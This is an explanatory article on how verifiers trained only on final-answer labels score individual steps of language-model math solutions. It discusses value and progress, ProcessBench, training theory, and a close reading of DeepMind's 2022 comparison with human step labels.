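# Outcome-trained verifiers as scorers of individual reasoning steps

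## What does it mean to score a reasoning step?

Large language models usually write out solutions to mathematics problems step by step, ending with an answer. A verifier is a second model that scores such a solution. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempts at the same problem, to guide a search through partial solutions, and as a reward when training the model that writes the solutions. A step is defined by convention, often as a line of text and sometimes as a paragraph.

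Verifiers learn from labeled examples. The easiest label to obtain is the outcome label, which marks a whole solution as right or wrong. A program can usually assign it by comparing the final answer with a known one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labeled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the label.

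Outcome labels also don't show where a failed solution went wrong, and they mark any solution with the right final answer as correct, even if its reasoning is wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. In a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied, and got the correct answer, 12. A solution with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step is called a false positive solution.

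The alternative is to have people check the steps. A human step label is a person's judgment of whether a solution is still error-free after a given step.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier trained only on outcome labels. A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a solution, however it was trained. The first name describes the training data and the second describes the output, so one model can be both. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained outputs a verdict after every step, as their PRM does, although ORMs are usually described as judging only final answers, as in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Their ORM was trained to predict the outcome label of the whole solution at every step, while their PRM was trained to predict a human label for each step. An ORM can therefore score steps without having been trained on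 labels for whether individual steps were right, and it is not obvious what those scores measure.

### Correctness, value and progress

Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in total if there are three boxes of 12 pens and 5 loose pens. It writes a solution in three steps and gets 42. The right answer is 41, and the error is in the addition.

| Step | Text | Human step label | Value after the step | Progress |
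|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | the problem alone | – | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | 3 boxes of 12 pens make 36 | correct | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 36 + 5 = 42 | incorrect | 0.10 | −0.85 |
| 3 | The answer is 42 | incorrect | 0 | −0.10 |

These values are invented for illustration, but they follow the same patterns as real ones. The last three columns hold different quantities, and researchers have called each of them a step score.

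Correctness, shown in the human column, is a property of the prefix, meaning the problem together with the solution up to a given step. The first error is in step 2, so the prefix that ends at step 1 is correct and every longer prefix is incorrect.

Value is the probability that a specified model, continuing from a prefix, reaches the correct answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write it as the expected score over the model's possible continuations, where a continuation scores 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. After step 1 the value is 0.95 because the model can still make a mistake. After step 2 it is 0.10 because in one continuation out of ten the model notices that 36 + 5 is 41 and corrects the error. After step 3 it is 0 because the wrong answer is already written and the model can no longer correct it.

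A step's progress is the value after it minus the value before it. In reinforcement learning, this is called the advantage. For step 2, it is 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85. Progress over the three steps adds up to −0.90, which is the final value (0) minus the starting value (0.90). The same holds for any finished solution, so progress divides the credit or blame for the outcome among the steps.

Nearly all the negative progress is therefore at step 2, where the mistake is, while the human labels mark both steps 2 and 3 as "incorrect". If the model had been unable to recover from the mistake, the value would already have been 0 after step 2, and step 3 would have had a progress of 0 but still been labeled "incorrect".

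The difference between value and progress matters for search. Setlur and colleagues describe two partial solutions, one promising and one not. A step from the promising one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the other raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps the prefixes with the highest value can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one, because value combines the step's effect with the chance of success before it.

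A prefix's value depends on both the text and the model that continues it, whereas the human label depends only on the text, or at least only on the text and a competent reader. Suppose a stronger model that habitually rechecks its arithmetic continues the pens solution after step 2. The value of that flawed prefix might be 0.85. If a model that can barely add continues from the sound prefix after step 1, the value of that prefix might be 0.15. The flawed prefix then scores far above the sound one, although the human labels are the same as before. Setlur and colleagues make the corresponding point about progress. A very capable model can succeed from almost any prefix and a very weak model fails from almost any prefix, so for both models progress is close to zero at nearly every step, good or bad. They give the example of a step that merely restates the question, which leaves a strong model's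 chances of success unchanged.

Value and correctness would coincide if a model always finished correctly from a sound prefix and never repaired a flawed one. Real models sometimes fail from sound prefixes and sometimes repair flawed ones, and how often they do so depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem.

Researchers use the term "process reward model" (PRM) loosely, so two papers on PRMs can be measuring different things. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) warn in a footnote that some papers define a PRM as an estimate of eventual success and others as a judgment of each step, and they choose the second definition. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the first, defining the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the prefix.

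Researchers disagree about what a step score should measure. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, want a PRM to evaluate whether the current step is correct, and leave estimating future success to a separate value model. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, complain that PRMs measure only whether a step could lead to a correct and probably short answer, not whether the step is correct in an absolute sense. By contrast, Setlur and colleagues think a step score should help a model find correct answers. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps along the way, so scoring steps for mathematical correctness can be the wrong target.

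Which side is right seems to depend on what the score is for. If the only aim is more correct final answers, a wrong step is harmless as long as it doesn't make a correct final answer less likely. If a student is going to read the solution, or if the problem asks for a proof and has no short answer to check, the reader needs the steps to be correct, and value is at best a substitute for correctness.

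### How people mark steps

Once a solution contains an error, it can be unclear whether the steps after it count as correct. In the pens solution, step 3 faithfully copies the incorrect total from step 2, and a grader could call that step right or wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an algebraic example in which a solver computes x = 2 instead of x = 3. Each later line follows validly from the one before, but the solution as a whole is still on the wrong track.

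The usual solution is to mark only the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that states something incorrect, or one that a solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer. Every earlier step counts as correct, while that step and all later ones count as incorrect. This rule gives the pens solution its labels of correct, incorrect, incorrect. Pandit and colleagues label every step separately but are nearly as strict. They count any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect and explicitly refuse the "error carried forward" credit that a lenient examiner might give to step 3.

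*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, the largest collection of human step labels for mathematics that researchers commonly train on. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labelers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. For about 95% of the data, labeling ended at the first negative step, so PRM800K mostly has no labels for the steps after a mistake.

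Two details of how PRM800K was built affect what a model can learn from it. First, the researchers gave labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their best current PRM rated highly, reasoning that such a solution must contain at least one step the PRM had misjudged. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly, although 73% of the individual steps are correct. Second, the labelling instructions reserve "positive" for correct steps that also move towards the solution, and call correct steps that don't "neutral", so labels meant to record correctness also record some progress. Researchers often undo this by merging the two classes, as Zheng and colleagues, for instance, do when they train on PRM800K.

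Human step labels are expensive because checking a step takes someone who could more or less have written it. Before the main phase of PRM800K, every labeler had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, and the team kept mixing in control questions afterwards. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems, which left labels for 1,560 solutions. Labeling harder mathematics is much more expensive. Hard2Verify consists of 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, with 1,860 steps in all, and took more than 500 hours of human work, or roughly a quarter of an hour per step. Outcome labels for problems with checkable answers cost almost nothing by comparison, which is the reason to try to get step scores from them.

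### ProcessBench and its F1 score

To test whether a step score tracks human judgment, researchers need human labels that the verifier has not trained on. Most use ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions that twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote to problems from four public test sets.

| Subset | Problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 207 | 193 |
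| MATH | competition | 594 | 406 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 661 | 339 |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 759 | 241 |

Zheng and colleagues started with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers in each subset. The counts in the table are uneven because annotators found errors in many solutions with right answers, and more often on harder problems. Before annotation, a language model re-divided the solutions to make the steps similar in size, since some were originally split into fragments and others into long blocks.

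The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an examination, but they hesitated over the olympiad problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people marked each solution for its first error, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. The researchers dropped solutions on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% overall. Agreement was harder to reach on flawed solutions than on sound ones. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on 47.8% of the flawed ones and 80.1% of the sound ones. The labels are probably as good as such labels get, but the test lacks the hardest cases, and annotators sometimes agreed only by majority on where the first error was. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, used the same first-error scheme for science and logic problems and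 discarded about 15%.

A verifier must identify the first wrong step or declare the solution sound. For the pens solution, only "step 2" earns credit; "step 3" and "no error" are both wrong. Many verifiers output a number for each step instead of a verdict, so the evaluator chooses a cut-off and takes the first step that falls below it. With the values in the pens table, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.95 gives step 2. On real data, the result depends more on the choice of cut-off. Zheng and colleagues use the cut-off that gives the best result on the GSM8K subset, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets it on the MATH subset.

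The result for each subset is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM800K, and on GSM8K it located the first error in 53.1% of flawed solutions and passed 95.3% of sound ones, by the breakdown that Zhang and colleagues give. Its F1 is

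2 × 53.1 × 95.3 ÷ (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2.

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean is used because it sits closer to the weaker of the two accuracies. A verifier that approves everything would average 50 but get an F1 of 0. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, list a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model that comes close to this when prompted to act as a critic. It passes 97.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but finds the first error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones, which gives it an F1 of 32.5. Papers tend to quote a single ProcessBench figure, the plain average of the four subset scores, which is 56.5 for the model trained on PRM800K.

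The older and still common way to test a verifier is best-of-N. Researchers sample N solutions to each problem, keep the one the verifier scores highest, and report how often the kept solution has the right final answer. Because only the final answer counts, a verifier can do well on this test without being able to locate the error in a bad solution.

Value and the human label happen to agree on where the pens solution goes wrong, so a verifier that had learned value from outcome labels would appear to grade its steps well. Uesato and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K, where their ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it had trained on. But value and the human label could disagree if a different model continued from step 2, or if the problem were harder. This leaves open when a score learned from outcomes tracks the human label.

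## How can a label on the final answer teach a model about earlier steps?

An ORM can learn to score steps if developers use a solution's outcome label as the training target at every point in the solution. The verifier outputs a score after each step or each token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss compares each score with that same label. Solutions that begin with the same step can end correctly or incorrectly. The score with the lowest average loss after that step is therefore the fraction of those solutions that end correctly, which estimates the value of the prefix.

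### Ten solutions with the same first step

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem. All ten open with the same first step, and six of them reach the right answer. (The numbers are invented.) After step 1 the verifier has identical text in front of it in all ten cases, so it must output the same score v each time. The target is 1 in six cases and 0 in four, and the squared errors add up to

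6(v − 1)² + 4v².

Suppose ten solutions share a prefix, and six of them reach the correct answer and are labelled 1, while the other four are labelled 0. If the verifier gives the prefix a score of v, the total squared error is 6(1 − v)² + 4v². A score of 1 gives a total of 4, and a score of 0.5 gives 2.5. The slope is 20v − 12, so the total reaches its minimum of 2.4 at v = 0.6. Cross-entropy, the other common loss, is −6 log v − 4 log(1 − v) here and is also lowest at 0.6. For any prefix and any number of solutions, both losses are lowest at the average label of the solutions that share the prefix. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove this for squared error in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, and Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) give the cross-entropy version in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*. When Cobbe and colleagues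 tried both losses on their verifier, the choice made a negligible difference.

Suppose the ten solutions diverge at step 2. Seven take a correct second step, and six of them succeed. The other three make an arithmetic mistake and fail. The best scores after step 2 are 6/7, or about 0.86, for the correct step and 0 for the mistake. Subtracting the score of 0.60 after step 1 gives progress of +0.26 for the correct step and −0.60 for the mistake. The mistake gets a large negative number, even though nobody labeled step 2, because the solutions that contain it fail, while most of those that share the same opening and avoid it succeed.

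A correct prediction at one point equals the average of the correct predictions at the next point, a property Maystre and colleagues call temporal consistency. Here, averaging the possible scores after step 2 gives 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0, or about 0.6, which is the score after step 1.

With enough samples, the average label for a prefix approaches the probability that the model that wrote the solutions will succeed from there. In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) therefore treat an ORM as the value function of the model that generated its training data. The scores also depend on how developers select that data. Maystre and colleagues kept one right and one wrong solution for each GSM8K problem, so the score that best fits the labels before step 1 is 0.5 on every problem, however often the model solves it.

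### Scoring every token or only the last

Many classifiers and reward models train with a loss on the last token alone. The scores after earlier steps don't appear in that loss, so in the example above, a score of 0.6, 0.1 or 0.99 after step 1 would give the same loss. The same network weights produce the early and late scores, so the early ones may still carry some information, but training does nothing to bring them close to the value.

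Maystre and colleagues measured the difference on ordinary text classification. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model to identify the topic of a document, once with a loss on the last token and once with a loss on every token, and then cut the test documents short. On one dataset, OHSUMED, the accuracies in percent were:

| Tokens read | Always guessing the commonest topic | Loss on last token | Loss on every token |
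|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 30.5 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 45.0 | 65.5 |
| all | 16.0 | 80.6 | 81.1 |

The two models are almost equally good on whole documents, but after four tokens, the one trained on the last token is hardly better than guessing.

Cobbe and colleagues made the same comparison for mathematics in 2021, though they tested only the scores of finished solutions. Their default verifier, which they described as a token-level value function, made a prediction after every token. They compared it with a verifier that made one prediction per solution, judging both by how often the top-scored solution had the right answer. The token-level verifier learned more slowly because predicting from a partial solution is noisier, but it eventually performed better and was still improving late in training, by which time the other had begun to overfit. They hypothesized that the extra predictions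 encourage the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing final answers.

Another of their experiments weakens that explanation. When they trained the solution-level verifier with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly disabling parts of the network during training, it performed about as well as the token-level one. The token-level verifier's advantage may have come largely from resistance to overfitting, rather than from anything specific to steps. Their evidence about the scores inside a solution consists of five hand-picked examples. In one, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning but a right answer, as a human grader would. In another, it rejected a correct solution.

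### Steering a search

If the score after each step estimates value, it can guide a model during generation. Yu and colleagues used it in a beam search, which develops several partial solutions in parallel. With a budget of 20 samples and a beam of 5, the search samples four possible next steps for each of five partial solutions, scores the 20 resulting prefixes with the verifier and keeps the best five. It repeats this until the solutions are complete and returns the one with the highest final score.

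They tested the method on GSM8K and on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 20 samples, the search solved 69.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 65.5% when an outcome-trained verifier chose among 20 finished solutions. In the Game of 24, the search solved 78.7%, compared with 65.3%. With 100 samples the gaps shrank to about 2 and 3 points, and for a stronger generator, Mistral 7B, the gap on GSM8K disappeared.

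Yu and colleagues also trained a verifier on labels for whether each step was logically correct and used it to guide the same search. On GSM8K it did as well as the outcome-trained verifier. With 20 samples, about 66% of the solutions in the last round were right with either verifier. It failed in the Game of 24, where a correct step can make the answer unreachable. For example, a player given 1, 1, 4 and 6 can multiply them all to make 24. The step "1 + 1 = 2" is correct, but it leaves 2, 4 and 6, which cannot make 24. Labels for correctness agreed with labels for being both correct and helpful towards the answer on 98.6% of steps in GSM8K and 56.9% in the Game of 24.

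A test on GSM8K can hardly distinguish a verifier that has learned value from one that has learned correctness, because agreement is as high as 98.6%.

Newer systems use the same method at a larger scale. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a token-level value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models, labeling every token with the final outcome of its trace. *KARL* (2026) applies the method to an agent that searches for information. At each step, a 4-billion-parameter value model picks the most promising of several candidates. A step can be a piece of reasoning, a search query, or a summary.

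### Turning scores into step labels

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, used an ORM to produce step labels for training another verifier. Their starting point is a theorem that the ORM's score after a step approximates the probability of reaching the correct answer from there, for which they rely on Yu and colleagues' proof. They then compute the relative change in the score at each step:

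(score after the step − score before the step) ÷ score before the step.

If the score falls by half or more, they mark that step and all later ones as wrong. In the pens problem, the false sum lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.10, a relative change of −0.89, so the rule reproduces the human labels. But because the rule divides by the earlier score, it counts a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 (60%) as an error and ignores a fall from 0.95 to 0.50 (47%), which is a much larger drop in probability.

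To check the rule, Lu and colleagues collected solutions containing calculation errors, which they defined as equations whose two sides are unequal. They report a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.5, and a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.9. These are good results for a model trained without step labels, but the test covers only mistakes that are visible in a single line. A solver who misreads the question, or adds when they should multiply, can write equations that all balance.

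The derived labels did little to improve the verifier that produced them. Lu and colleagues continued training it on its own labels and had it choose among five GSM8K solutions from each of three models. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for one model's solutions and about 0.2 for the other two. A fresh verifier trained only on the derived labels did worse than the original for all three, by 1.3 to 2.7 points. This is unsurprising, because the labels contain no information that wasn't already in the ORM's scores. However, they take much less computation to produce. Labeling a GSM8K solution this way requires processing 127 tokens on average, compared with 2,808 for the usual method of sampling continuations from each step. The ORM can also label solutions to problems with no known answer, and adding 7,000 such problems gave a further gain of about 2 points.

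### Repairing reward models that score only the last token

The reward models that developers use to make chatbots more helpful mostly learn from preferences. A person or a language model picks the better of two responses, and the usual loss is

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where r is the score at a response's last token and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. This loss leaves all the earlier scores free. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms to it that make the earlier scores meaningful.

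The lookahead term is the sum of the squared differences between each earlier token's score and the last token's score. It is smallest when each earlier score equals the expected final score given the text so far. The argument is the same as for the ten solutions, with the model's final score in place of the outcome label.

The smoothness term is the sum of squared differences between each score and the next. We can find the scores that minimize it by working backwards from the end. The best score at the second-to-last token is the expected final score. The best score one token earlier is the expected value of that, which is again the expected final score, and so on back to the start. This works only if the later score in each pair is a fixed target, so Nikulkov blocks training from adjusting it to fit the earlier one. Otherwise, the best score at a token would be halfway between the previous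 score and the expected next one, and the scores would lag behind the text.

Both terms have counterparts in reinforcement learning, where a value function can learn either from final results or from its own next prediction. Learning from the next prediction reduces noise because that prediction already averages over many endings, whereas the outcome label for an early prefix also depends on everything that happened afterwards. Maystre and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which every sequence passes through layers of W possible states. With plenty of data, using next-step transitions instead of final labels makes the expected squared error for an early state W times smaller. However, errors in later predictions spread to earlier ones.

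Nikulkov trained models of several sizes on a public set of preference pairs and checked how often the score halfway through each response already ranked the better response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The comparison included Maystre and colleagues' temporal-consistency loss and implicit PRMs, which score text by log-probability ratios against a reference model, as in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The accuracies at the middle token, in percent, were:

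| Base model | Ordinary reward model | Implicit PRM | Temporal-consistency loss | Nikulkov's two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | – | 88.9 |

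At the middle token, the ordinary models are at or near chance until the base model is large, and even then they reach only 60%. With the two added terms, the largest model reaches 88.9% there without losing accuracy at the last token (93.6%, against 93.5% for the ordinary model). On the smallest base models, the implicit PRMs are well ahead at the middle token, but they are less accurate on finished responses at every size.

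Nikulkov also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics solutions labeled by their final answers, because a preference between two chatbot responses differs greatly from a judgment about a step in a proof. The model's average F1 on ProcessBench was 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit PRM with the same base model and 56.5 for the Qwen model trained on PRM800K. The lead over the implicit PRM is small enough that the choice of cut-off could matter. The training data made a much larger difference, since the same method scored 23.7 when trained on the chatbot preferences.

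Nikulkov also tested whether the intermediate scores equal the expected final score, and found that they do only approximately. If they were exactly equal, the current score wouldn't predict how much the score changes by the end. But the remaining change correlated positively with the current score, so responses that already scored high tended to gain more afterwards than responses that scored low. The intermediate scores were too close to the average, and the model wasn't making full use of the text it had read.

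### What the network adds

The derivation assumes that training can set each prefix's score independently. But most prefixes longer than a step or two occur only once in the training data, even with 100 solutions per problem, because models phrase things differently each time. The average label for such a prefix is the label of the one solution that contains it. A network that memorized the training set would therefore minimize the loss by scoring 0 after every step of every failed solution, including the correct steps before the mistake.

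The scores are useful because the network doesn't memorize everything. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on each solution only once, and a network that handles many prefixes with the same weights tends to give similar prefixes similar scores. In effect it averages over similar prefixes, so what the score measures depends on which prefixes the network treats as similar. A line such as "36 + 5 = 42" has something in common with every other false sum in the data, and solutions with false sums mostly fail. Recognizing false sums therefore lowers the loss, so a verifier can learn something close to checking arithmetic without step labels.

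An ORM can also lower its loss by using anything else that correlates with success or failure. Havrilla and colleagues describe a model that nearly always fails at division. An ORM trained on its solutions can give a division problem a low score before the first step, and a developer looking for the first error would then find one where there is none. They tried to correct this by training the ORM on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. The starting scores moved to about 0.5, but accuracy on individual GSM8K steps, measured against labels from sampled continuations, stayed at 73% to 74%, so problem difficulty was apparently not the main cause of the ORM's errors.

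Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier paired with a small generator, which suggested to them that the verifier often relies on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. Maystre and colleagues' GSM8K verifier, trained with their temporal-consistency loss, could tell right solutions from wrong ones with almost 70% accuracy after eight tokens. Eight tokens seldom contain a finished calculation, so the verifier must have relied mostly on how a solution opens. That is legitimate for estimating value, since some openings lead to failure more often, but an unpromising opening need not contain a mistake.

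A trained network's estimates can also be far from the correct values. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) examined the value networks trained alongside language models during reinforcement learning on MATH and GSM8K. These networks minimize the squared error between the score at each token and the final outcome. This is the same objective as in the ten solutions, but here the correct values change because the model generating the solutions is still training. The estimates were often poor, and when the networks had to rank alternative next steps from the same prefix, they did barely better than chance. Ranking is hard partly because most steps hardly change the chance of success, so a network can predict outcomes fairly well overall and still be unable to tell which of two next steps is better.

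## Did the first outcome-trained verifiers agree with human graders?

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared an ORM's verdicts on individual steps with human labels. The verdicts matched the human labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels, the kind used to train the ORM, on only 77%. The researchers called this result somewhat surprising and warned that it might not hold outside mathematics.

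They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, then used it to sample 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems, nearly 700,000 in all. The ORM began as a copy of the same model and trained on the sampled solutions.

The researchers collected human labels for three solutions per problem, using only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. They measured agreement on a validation set of 162 solutions with 913 steps in total. They say they built this set by the same procedure, so it presumably has the same restriction, and at three solutions each it would cover only about 54 problems.

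### What the gap between 85% and 77% can show

Human and outcome labels differ only on the sound steps before the first mistake in a failed solution and on the steps from the first mistake onward in a false positive solution. The 8-point gap therefore means that, on the steps where they differ, the ORM matched the human label about 73 more times than it matched the outcome label.

A verifier can produce such a gap without checking any steps. Take an invented six-step solution that goes wrong at step 4 and ends with a wrong answer, and a verifier that outputs "correct" until the last step and only then looks at the answer:

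| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step label | correct | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Outcome label | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Verifier | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct | incorrect |

This verifier matches four of the six human labels and one of the six outcome labels. The outcome labels on steps 1 to 3 depend on a later mistake, so nobody reading only those steps could predict them reliably. We'd expect some of the gap between these counts from any verifier that gives high scores early in a solution.

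The choice of problems makes this more of a concern. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, its chance of solving that problem is at most about one half. An ORM that estimated value perfectly would often give such problems a low score from the start, and so would agree with the outcome labels on the early steps. But the fine-tuned model solved about 59% of all GSM8K test problems in a single attempt, so an ORM that couldn't tell hard problems from easy ones might reasonably start with "correct". On these problems that default would match the human labels, so the ORM could appear good at judging steps because it couldn't judge a problem's difficulty.

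An appendix repeats the comparison on the last step alone, which partly answers the objection. The solution is complete by then, so there are no later mistakes to predict, and human and outcome labels differ only on false positive solutions. Uesato and colleagues report that the ORM still agreed more with the human labels, and that the results were similar to those for all steps, with "slightly higher agreement everywhere". The ORM must therefore have rejected more false positive solutions than it accepted, even though outcome labels mark all of them as correct. If the gap was again about 8 points, it rejected roughly 13 more than it accepted.

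This is better evidence than the 85%, but a verifier that rejected every finished solution would also match the human label on every false positive. It would be right fairly often on problems that the model usually fails, too. To rule out this explanation, we need to know whether the ORM could tell sound solutions from unsound ones that reach the same answer.

The sample is also small. Steps in the same solution are not independent, and if we count solutions instead of steps, the 85% has a margin of error of up to 5 or 6 points.

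### Choosing among solutions with the same answer

Uesato and colleagues also used the ORM to choose among 96 sampled solutions to each test problem. They summed the ORM's scores for the solutions that reached each answer, took the answer with the highest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer. The solutions compared in this last step all have the same final answer, so a verifier that scored only the answer could not rank them. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common answer and returns a random solution that reaches it.

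Human graders then checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system. Trace error is the share of these solutions that contain a wrong step. Two graders read each solution. In the table, the lower end of each range counts only solutions that both graders faulted, and the upper end counts those that at least one faulted.

| Solutions written by | Chosen by | Trace error (%) | Range (%) | Wrong final answers (%) |
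|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on human solutions | majority vote | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 | 22.3 |
| Same | ORM | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 | 14.8 |
| Same | PRM | 3.5 | 0.5–6.5 | 14.1 |
| Few-shot model trained on final answers | majority vote | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 | 23.5 |
| Same | ORM | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 | 16.6 |
| Few-shot model trained against an ORM | ORM | 5.5 | 2.6–8.4 | 13.8 |

For the model fine-tuned on human solutions, choosing solutions with the ORM cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error fell from 4.8% to 0.6% if both graders must object, and from 18.0% to 8.3% if one is enough. The ranges before and after are wide and overlap, but the error falls by more than half on either count. A verifier that was merely pessimistic couldn't do this. I expect some of the improvement came from other features that sound solutions share, such as tidy writing, but the ORM was clearly responding to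 something in the solutions besides their answers.

The graders' judgments were noisy. They agreed with each other 87% of the time on whether a whole solution was sound, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. When labeling the training solutions, annotators had agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. They printed five randomly chosen examples of trace errors and disagreed with the grader about one, which the grader had faulted for a blank line before the answer.

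The PRM did slightly better than the ORM, at 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in 200. But because they had so few human-labeled solutions to train on, the researchers started the PRM from the ORM's weights, so we would expect the two verifiers to make similar choices.

There is some sign that the ORM's scores were less useful in the middle of a solution. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used the verifier to choose each next step from several candidates, rather than to choose among complete solutions. This raised the rate of wrong final answers by about 1 percentage point with the PRM and 3 with the ORM. The first author looked at some of the failures and attributed them mainly to the model writing the solutions, because its candidates for a step often all contained the same mistake. That doesn't explain why the error rate rose more with the ORM than with the PRM.

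### Training a model against the ORM

The last three rows of the table concern a "few-shot" model, which learned from almost no human-written reasoning. It saw five worked examples in its prompt, and Uesato and colleagues then improved it by expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly samples solutions and trains on a selection of them. One version trained on every solution with a correct final answer, and the other on the solution that the ORM scored highest out of 96.

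The model trained on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 5.5% for the model trained against the ORM, when the ORM chose among both models' solutions at test time. The second model also got fewer final answers wrong, although the ORM predicts imperfectly whether an answer is correct. The researchers' explanation was that the ORM had learned to imitate feedback on steps, and so rewarded solutions that reached the right answer through correct reasoning.

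The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. If we count only the solutions that both graders faulted, trace error was 2.1% for the model trained on final answers and 2.6% for the one trained against the ORM, so the advantage disappears. The improvement comes entirely from solutions on which the graders disagreed. One method also keeps every correct solution while the other keeps only the best of 96, so some of the benefit could come from training on fewer and cleaner solutions.

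For the model that had already learned from human solutions, training against either reward model made little difference to trace error. The error was 3.4% after training against the ORM and 3.8% after training against the PRM, compared with 4.4% when the ORM was used only to choose among samples.

### Why an ORM might learn to check steps

Uesato and colleagues suspected that an ORM can recognize correct steps more easily than it can work out the final answer. It would have to solve the problem internally to check an answer directly, but it can detect the error in "2 days in a day" from that sentence alone. Wrong steps also seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, so an ORM that checks steps loses little on the occasional false positive.

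If this account is right, ORMs should judge steps better when outcomes follow more closely from the steps. Havrilla and colleagues found some support for this in tests of ORMs built on 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. On SVAMP, a set of easier word problems that mostly need three steps or fewer, step accuracy was 77% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger one, compared with 73% to 74% on GSM8K. The larger model also solved more of the SVAMP problems than the smaller one (about 70%, against 58%), so a sound beginning more often led to a right answer in its training data. The researchers labeled steps by sampling continuations, and these labels matched their own judgments on 94% of 257 steps. About half the labels in each test set were positive, so a verifier couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict.

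But on GSM8K, the larger model's ORM was no better than the smaller model's. The 73% on a balanced test is also much less impressive than the 85% sounds, although the two figures come from different models and different kinds of label.

### Process supervision on harder problems

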